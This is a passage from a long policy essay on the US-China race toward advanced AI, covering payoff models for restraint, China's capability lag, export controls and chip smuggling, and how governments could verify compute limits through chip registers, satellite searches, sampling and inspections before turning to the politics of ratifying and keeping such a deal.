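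Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could survive imperfect verification. They give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But their first premise implies that a country left behind would be at its rival's mercy, so 0 is far too high a score for that outcome. If the score is −20, the government should hold back only if it sees more than a 72 percent chance that its rival will too. If the premise is right, good verification is more important than they suggest.

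Katzke and Futerman object only to a race for superintelligence, not to America keeping a general technological advantage. They think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI development. But the two are hard to tell apart while the same companies pursue superintelligence and sell chatbots and coding tools, and each commercial model is a step toward the next.

### Would the winner get the winnings?

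Katzke and Futerman say the prize for winning a race to advanced AI is too dangerous to pursue. Graylin says the prize is much smaller than it looks, at least for the first company to build the technology.

Graylin says many AI executives and investors privately expect the first company with AGI to collect an amount close to the wages of all white-collar workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He sees the same hope in the IPO filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, with about 80 percent of that in business applications. The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software, so Graylin concludes that most of the rest of that market must be wages.

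He gives several reasons why the money would go elsewhere:

- A lead doesn't last. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month.
- Cheaper rivals drive prices down. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its V4 Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5.
- The businesses that use AI keep much of the gain. Graylin and two colleagues studied 51 successful deployments and found that results depended on how a business reorganised its work, rather than on which model it bought.
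- Customers eventually have enough. Energy use per person levelled off in rich countries, and Graylin expects the same to happen with AI while the cost of training each new model keeps rising.

He writes that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition will push the price of a $4 loaf toward $0.40, and most of the benefit will go to people who eat bread. His precedent is Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Cisco was right about the internet and its sales kept growing, but its shares lost more than 85 percent of their value and took 25 years to recover.

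The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 supports his point about prices. The Chinese company Moonshot priced the model well below comparable American ones, which raised doubts about how long American companies could keep their prices up, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

But Graylin's evidence comes from models that companies sell, while the people he disagrees with have in mind a model that a company might keep for itself. A company with a system that could do AI research better than any human might use it to build the next system, or to trade, design drugs and write software for its own profit. Competitors couldn't undercut a product that wasn't for sale. If the company's lead grew faster than rivals could copy it, the comparison with Cisco would fail, because Cisco couldn't use its routers to design better ones. Graylin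 doesn't expect such a runaway lead, but we can't tell from today's prices whether he is right.

A government may also have reasons to race that a company lacks. If cheap AI makes American consumers and factories better off, the United States gains even if OpenAI's shareholders lose money. Graylin's argument should therefore concern investors more than governments. It still weakens the case for racing, because a country can enjoy most of that gain without being first. In the simple game, this narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and sharing, so less danger is needed to make restraint worthwhile.

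### How far behind is China?

The value of racing also depends on how close the rival is, and estimates differ widely. Some measure the gap in time. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Decoder reports a separate estimate for open-weight models by Britain's AI Security Institute. Other sources compare scores, including Stanford University's AI Index, described by Business Today (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

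| Estimate from | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Graylin | Frontier models in spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Stanford, in Business Today | Best models in March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
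| China Daily | Top models in October 2026 | About 3 percent |

The gap between Chinese and American models can be both 3 percent and eight months, because a few points on a benchmark may take months to gain. The gap in months also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Suppose one American model scores 80 in January, another scores 90 in July, and a Chinese model scores 85 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind the January model, which it outscores, but only one month behind the July model, which it has yet to match. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* therefore gives a range for the current gap and a separate figure for the longer trend.

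Benchmarks also differ on which country has led. Stanford researchers write that American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 divided opinion further, because it beat models that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently been selling as their best and trailed only their newest. Ryan Fedasiuk, a critic of Beijing's AI diplomacy, took it as proof that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But when British and American government testers asked it to carry out cyberattacks, it did significantly worse than the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A model can nearly match its rivals at office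 work while remaining well behind at breaking into computers, which matters more to a defence ministry.

A lag of about four to eight months for publicly available models fits most of this evidence. The gap between the laboratories' best models could be larger, since American companies withhold some of theirs from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Open-weight models make any lead less exclusive. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the best American models. Graylin reports that six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight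 at the end of May.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes this as a Chinese strategy in which low prices attract users, whose improvements attract more users. Graylin sees less planning, and says Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business while DeepSeek wanted to recruit researchers. Either way, if a country wins the race by half a year, a model nearly as good as the winning one may be free to download soon afterwards.

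China's strength in AI also doesn't depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer fails or agrees to slow down, others can take its place.

### What export controls have done

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Graylin writes that by May 2026 China seemed to have bought none because Beijing required its companies to get approval first, so some of China's shortage now results from its own government's policy.

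Graylin wants to narrow the controls but accepts that they have held back Chinese chipmakers, whose products remain one or two generations behind the best Western ones. The controls have not kept Chinese developers from following closely behind the Americans.

The controls may still have slowed China, which might have caught up completely without them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that opinion, but a ninefold American advantage in compute very likely makes some difference.

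China was also never fully cut off from American technology. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese developers relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but that analysts think this explains only part of the companies' progress. Graylin replies that most laboratories distil one another's models, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

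In November 2026, the American government and American AI companies acted together against these methods. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the effect on Chinese developers as sudden and severe. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that their models may fall as much as nine months behind. This crackdown is a better test of the controls than the previous four years were. If Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that denying China compute can secure a long lead.

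The harm from the export controls is easier to see. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, who has written on the subject with Graylin, puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated by limiting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Western manufacturers need. The controls also gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips, and the more it makes, the less America can offer or threaten in a negotiation.

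*Racing to the Precipice* offers a formula that helps explain why people disagree about export controls. A leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between competitors. Supporters of the controls focus on the lead. If it grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.4, safety rises from 0.5 to 1. But if the controls also double enmity, which is what critics focus on, safety stays at 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity between countries this precisely, but anyone judging a policy that widens the lead needs to consider its effect on enmity too.

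### Selling the race

Part of that enmity may come from how companies have talked about China. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money because China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided this was just a sales pitch.

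Others used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules.

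The race has also benefited defence contractors. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Amodei's views moved in the same direction as his industry's. In 2017, Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to Triolo in The Cairo Review.

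Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's controls. Transformer discloses this, and its account is critical of those groups.

These motives don't show that the race is imaginary, since people can profit from a claim that is true. The Chinese government's actions are better evidence. Its main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and in its latest five-year plan it promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less like an endpoint. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's compute into one project, which a serious attempt to reach AGI first would probably require.

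The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. They have much less money for it than their American competitors but trail by only a few months, which suggests they are spending it well. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) described China and the United States as still racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks, and even Graylin agrees that the competition is real.

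Chinese and American companies are probably in a real race to build better models, and American companies have probably exaggerated the Chinese government's part in it. That exaggeration can do harm even if nobody intends it. In the more dangerous version of the simple game, a government will race if it thinks the other is less than 58 percent likely to hold back, even if it is wrong. The other government then has good reason to race too.

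This may already have happened on a small scale. The American action plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai just after its release, a Chinese participant said the declaration had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Better-informed speeches in Washington would help those people a little, and would help much more if each government could find out what the other's laboratories were building.

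## Could each side check that the other complied?

A government that agreed to limit AI would want to know how many advanced chips its rival had and where they were, what the chips were doing, whether any training run exceeded the limit, and what the rival's researchers were working on. These get harder to check in roughly that order, because chips are physical goods that are made and sold, while a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads.

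Most proposals for checking compliance concentrate on compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one of the most promising things to check because frontier developers need it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the checks in eight proposals. They think governments could track new chips and supervise those in known data centres, but that an agreement would probably fail first at finding hidden chips.

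### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones. Inspectors in a handful of factories could register every chip and track it to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. But China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories, and any factory that kept them out would have to stop production.

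Chips already on the market are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million had gone to China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Governments could learn more by demanding the sellers' customer records, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might still be missing.

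These totals are in H100-equivalents, which count a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges, most of which extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. That is precise enough for studying the industry, but a register meant to catch cheats would need the sellers' own sales records and physical counts of the chips.

Experience with American export controls suggests that chips are hard to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations cover nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips,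 but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

A register would also compare imports with the chips on site, so that case also shows the method can flag a possible violation. Trade records can reveal much smaller deals. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips inside larger contracts. An agreement might work better than export controls because a Chinese owner could declare smuggled chips and then use them openly.

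### Finding hidden data centres

If the records leave chips unaccounted for, the other side has to search for the buildings that house them. Satellites are good at finding data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. That many chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers normally found beside much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

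Small sites are hard to find because one with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Outside researchers are quickly getting better at this. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, up from the 15 percent available to Koopmanschap and Barten. It covers sites in China, including one in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment.

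That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, is about 0.85 kilowatts. A hidden data centre full of Huawei chips would therefore need two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. It would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so American controls on chip sales may have made Chinese cheating a little easier to detect.

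Electricity records can reveal a building that draws the same power day and night, which may be a data centre. But cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores also draw steady power. The local utility has to cooperate, and a site with its own generator might not appear in the records at all.

Whistleblowers could expose secret sites that technical monitoring misses. Suppose each person at a site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 staff, the chance that somebody reports it is 87 percent, but with 20 staff it falls to 18 percent. In an authoritarian country the chance is probably lower, because fear of prison would keep many of them quiet at once. Small sites are hard to find by any method because they use less power, leave fewer records and employ fewer people.

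### What the missing chips could do

Suppose a register misses 1.5 percent of 20 million top-end chips. If each of the 300,000 missing chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 1.2 × 10^20. They would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 96 days.

Both inputs, the stock of chips and the speed of each one, are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Google's 5 million made up roughly a quarter. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year, which would bring the stock to about 52 million by the end of 2026. The speed assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the major laboratories now widely train models with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations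 a second at its peak, or about 8 × 10^14 if it reaches 40 percent of that in practice.

| World stock and useful speed per chip | Hidden chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million at 4 × 10^14 | 300,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 52 million at 4 × 10^14 | 780,000 | 4 days | 37 days |
| 52 million at 8 × 10^14 | 780,000 | 2 days | 19 days |

These times assume that all the chips work as one, which is the best case for a side that cheats. At a single site, 780,000 H100s would need about 780 megawatts and be easy to see. Spread over 78 sites of 10 megawatts each, they might escape notice, but they would have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training.

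The 1.5 percent figure comes from Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's underlying estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence, for a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal. Alexander's figure is slightly more pessimistic than the top of that range.

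The number of chips is less reassuring than the percentage. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 350 million by the end of 2028, just before Plan A's deal takes effect, and the hidden chips would be 0.4 percent of it. But 1.5 million is nearly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million. At the newer speed, the hidden chips could finish a 10^27 run in ten days.

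Hiding chips would be easier for the United States than for China. About 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. To hide 1.5 percent of the world's stock, China would have to conceal about 15 percent of its own chips, but the United States only about 2 percent. Beijing would have at least as much reason to worry about cheating as Washington would, though most of the literature focuses on Chinese cheating.

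### Watching the chips at work

Permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that an inspector could tell apart, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. Someone walking through a data centre sees the same humming racks whether they are answering customers' questions or training a banned model. The proposals combine several ways around this:

- **Inspectors and cameras** make sure that nobody adds, removes or rewires chips. They can't read the calculations.
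- **Slower connections** between racks hinder training, in which chips constantly exchange large updates, much more than ordinary use, which mostly sends text. At 10 megabytes a second, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send. Training methods that need less communication weaken this limit.
- **Sampling** lets inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of work on a separate machine and compare the results. If 1 percent of the records are false and inspectors rerun 500, they have less than a 1 percent chance of missing every false one. They also need devices on the network cables, to show that the company has recorded all its work.
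- **Controls on the chips** could report a chip's location or refuse to perform a forbidden task. Older chips lack them, and an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time may find a way to disable them.

A company would save copies of its model during training so that inspectors could check the size of the declared run. The inspectors would pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If the result matched the later copy, they could be fairly confident that the company had described that part of the run honestly.

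Besides counting operations, inspectors would need to know which model each run started from. Otherwise, a company could train a model with 9 × 10^26 operations, save it, and call the next 9 × 10^26 a new run. Both runs would fall below a 10^27 limit, although the finished model had used nearly twice that many operations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expects that checking only overall totals, or the split between training and use, will be insufficient.

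Koopmanschap and Barten argue that supervision of known sites is workable because inspectors can, as a last resort, have the power cut. An inspector who can't tell what a machine is doing can still tell whether it is on. But cutting the power to settle a dispute over a company's records would also stop permitted work, and better methods of checking matter mainly because they let that work continue.

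### Checking research

Research is much harder to check than chips. Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban on dangerous research through the law, interviews and whistleblowers. Governments could also watch where leading researchers work. If forty specialists left their universities and stopped publishing in the same month, a foreign intelligence agency would have reason to investigate.

None of this would reliably catch a few people working with pen, paper and a modest computer. Interviewers may also need to know something about a forbidden method already to ask the right questions. Under Plan A, legal research would be published, so inspectors would not have to work out what the declared laboratories knew, but they would still have to look for secret ones.

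### Limits that have to move

Any fixed limit on operations, like MAGIC's, gets weaker as designs, data and training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^26 in two years and 10^24 in a little over six.

Under MIRI's agreement, the coalition could change the limits during negotiations or after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They expect that by the time an agreement begins, models trained at that limit will be more capable than they are now, possibly much more. Even with the research ban, the coalition would probably have to keep lowering the limit.

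Plan A instead holds back new algorithms while the supply of compute grows. A hidden stock of 1.5 million chips would then be a smaller share of the total each year, so it would matter less unless the secret project got hold of a much better algorithm.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred the reverse, which would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of compute, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Governments could check compliance more easily, but better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful every year, and there would be fewer legal chips to keep ahead of them.

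Another participant raised a harder case, in which both governments learn of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could then do this secretly on hidden chips. Counting large data centres would no longer detect violations, and the agreement would last only if each government was too frightened of the technology to use it.

### The band from 10^26 to 10^27

Belfield would regulate training runs above about 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list two plans, by Miotti and colleagues and by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, that would require licences for runs from 10^25 operations and ban runs above 10^27. The table shows how long hidden groups of H100s would take to reach different limits at the older speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

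| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 10 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 96 days |

Satellites are suited to checking a limit in this band. The smallest site they can reliably detect has about 10,000 chips, and it would need most of a year to pass 10^26 operations and eight years to pass 10^27. The same site could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 in about three days. MIRI's agreement would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Satellites can't detect a group that small, which is about 600 times below their threshold, so enforcement would depend on registers, informants and spies.

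Limits in this band are much less reassuring when we consider what companies could still build. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a 10^27 limit would permit runs twice that size, and they would use better algorithms. It would still constrain the industry, which Belfield expects to reach training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. I think a limit in this band could begin a slowdown but not sustain a halt. If algorithms improved as fast as in the example above, a 10^27 limit would move from the bottom row of the table to the row above it within two years.

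Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a group of chips can work, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. At 10^19, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years. A speed limit would be a useful addition to a limit on the total operations in a run, because inspectors could estimate the speed by counting the chips, without seeing any of the company's work.

### Inspectors and secrets

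Giving inspectors more access also makes spying easier. The owner of a data centre worries about protecting the model's weights, the training methods, customers' data and the security of the building. Training methods are the hardest to protect because they can be described in so little data. If a monitoring device leaked 1,000 bits a second, a model of a trillion bytes would take about 250 years to copy, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take 80 seconds.

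The two sides might struggle to agree on equipment for checking samples. The inspectors want to rerun the work on a machine they trust, but the owner fears that the machine will send its secrets back to them. If the owner supplies the machine, the inspectors may suspect that it was built to pass the test. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might solve this, because it can show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model. At present, producing such a proof takes vastly more computing than the original work, so inspectors could demand it only for tiny samples.

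*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sketches a system that would protect secrets and could fit into existing data centres, so neither country would have to trust a chip the other had made. It doesn't cover undeclared data centres, which its writer calls a very important problem whose solution is more political than technical. This is a large omission, since a country that cheated would presumably use one.

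Military secrecy is a harder obstacle to inspection than commercial secrecy, because money can't compensate a military for losing it. A company might accept inspection in exchange for access to chips, but an air force won't want Chinese or American inspectors near the computers that plan its missions. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects regulating the details of mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons to face severe political difficulty. A drone can carry its own AI model, so an inspector would have to open the drone to check it.

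Even a small exemption for military computers would be a big loophole. If each country could exempt 3 percent of its chips, the world's unmonitored share would be twice Alexander's 1.5 percent. A better compromise would let inspectors count the chips at a military site and measure their power and outside connections, without examining the work done there. Inspectors could then confirm that the site was too small or too poorly connected for a frontier training run. But the armed forces would have to accept a limit on the size of their secret data centres, and they may well refuse.

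### What is ready

| Method | Readiness in the 2025–26 literature | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search for sites above 10 megawatts | Ready now | Disguised sites |
| Sales and trade records | Ready now, with large gaps | Smuggling and access to sellers' books |
| Register of new chips | Technically ready | Access to factories |
| Inspectors, cameras and shutdown | Technically ready | Political cost |
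| Monitoring devices in data centres | One to two years | Development and testing |
| Secure tracking on chips | At least two years from mid-2025 | Tampering and older chips |
| Proofs that reveal no secrets | In research | Cost of computing them |
| Finding small or well-hidden sites | Unsolved | Too little to detect |
| Checking secret research | Unsolved | Ideas leave few traces |

The table's estimate for secure tracking on chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concludes that an agreement made before that tracking is ready would need physical inspections and the political will to allow them. Alexander's estimate for the data-centre devices dates from July 2026. Both technologies could easily arrive later than estimated, because they still have to be built and tested by people trying to defeat them.

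Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to verification. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Graylin puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion, so the increase would be $50 million to $500 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other country's help. The United States could start on both before reaching any agreement with China.

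Detecting small hidden sites may remain an unsolved problem. Koopmanschap and Barten don't know whether better detection could find them or whether they look too much like ordinary buildings, and they note that intelligence agencies may have methods the public doesn't know about. For now, a government signing an agreement could be fairly sure of catching a secret project the size of a leading laboratory if it were all in one place. It would be much less sure of catching one spread across dozens of warehouses, and it couldn't rule out that someone had found a way to use only one warehouse.

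## Would the two governments sign, and would the agreement last?

A government can use inspections to check whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but inspections don't give either government a reason to sign it or stay in it. Some critics think Washington and Beijing would never sign a deal to limit or share advanced AI. Others think they might sign, but that one of them would soon break it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by the newsletter writer Friedman, reports that Plan A's individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis also gives a signed deal about an even chance of lasting ten years, so the chance that the two countries sign it and it stays intact for a decade is roughly 2 to 8 percent.

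### Relative gains

A deal that would benefit both countries can still fail, because each also cares about whether the other gains more. Political scientists call this a concern about relative gains. It matters most between rivals that might fight, since a country can turn extra wealth or technology into weapons.

Plan A would give both countries far more AI compute but shrink the American lead, according to the plan's own projections, which the research group Forethought quotes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 8 percent. By 2040, their shares would be 35 and 20 percent of a world total about 10,000 times as large. The United States would have more than 4,000 times as much compute as before the deal, and China about 25,000 times as much. The American lead would fall from ten times China's compute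 to less than twice, and an American general planning for a war over Taiwan would care mostly about that change.

Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that it wins China over with the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, above all giving China American research and time to catch up. But if the terms preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Better monitoring can't fix this if every possible division of the benefits would be unacceptable to at least one side.

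This is a strong objection to Plan A as written, but acceptable terms may still exist. The two governments may value the same concession differently. China might care most about chips for its factories and hospitals, and the United States about keeping its lead in military systems. Relative gains also matter less if both countries stand to lose everything in a race, so the chances of a deal depend heavily on how seriously their leaders take that danger.

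China may not think it needs a deal. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and doubts that such a confident country would accept extremely invasive terms to avoid falling behind in one more. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That is probably true, but it suggests that the two governments may want a deal at different times.

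Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control, because foreign inspections would expose sensitive research and limit the Communist Party's power. The two governments also disagree about the UN's role and about which values the rules should reflect, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Taiwan and the Netherlands could also demand a lot in return for helping to control the chip supply, and Canada and Mongolia might not want to host data centres that a foreign power was ready to destroy.

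### Ratification, elections and lobbying

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with only 48 votes in favour. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement instead, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a successor can easily leave it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. A political agreement on AI would therefore be easier to sign than a treaty, but less likely to last.

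The president would also need Congress to pass laws and provide money, and companies could sue over the government's control of their property. Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." He thinks Plan A assumes each country would suddenly have the other's strengths, with Washington able to command industry as Beijing does and Beijing open to independent auditors.

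China's legislature would probably not block a treaty that Xi supported, but the Party could abandon it with as little resistance. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that a different treaty proposal would probably run into difficulty in China because the proposal is based on a misunderstanding of how one-party systems work.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would have to carry out most of any long agreement. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that only a right-wing president with firm support could make the deal, just as only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. Trump might fit that description, but he has rejected global regulation of AI.

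Companies could fight the deal at every stage. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in about a year to oppose AI rules. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed it. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. Compulsory inspections by Chinese officials would meet far more resistance than these voluntary reviews did.

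In a poll that Ferguson cites, however, 76 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including almost 80 percent of Trump voters. Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025. This public pressure could help a president pass safety laws at home, though many of the same voters might object to sharing American technology with China.

### The commitment problem

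An agreement that both governments sign in good faith could still fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when they could divide what they want peacefully and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger.

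In a simplified version of his argument, two countries divide 10 points a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining points, and each country loses 10 points from the war. Today each has an even chance of winning. After the first year, one country's chance will fall to 20 percent because its rival will have better weapons.

1. If they split the points evenly for ten years, each gets 50. Fighting now is worth only 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer the split.
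2. From the second year on, the weaker country can expect only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 points from a war. The stronger country can therefore keep the peace by giving it 8 points over the remaining nine years, and has no reason to give more.
3. The stronger country could make up for this in advance, but the most it can give in the first year is all 10 points. The weaker country then gets 18 in total.
4. Since 40 is more than 18, the country that expects to weaken attacks at once.

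Neither country in this example misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. The rising country would gladly promise an even split, but no court could make it keep the promise in year five. Fearon stresses that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is German leaders in 1914, who risked a world war partly because they didn't want to live with the foreign policy Russia could pursue as its military power grew.

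Whether peace holds depends on how fast power shifts. If the weaker country's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting would give it 10 + (0.45 × 90 − 10) = 40.5 points, and it would keep the peace. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this kind of breakdown in several situations that Fearon had treated separately.

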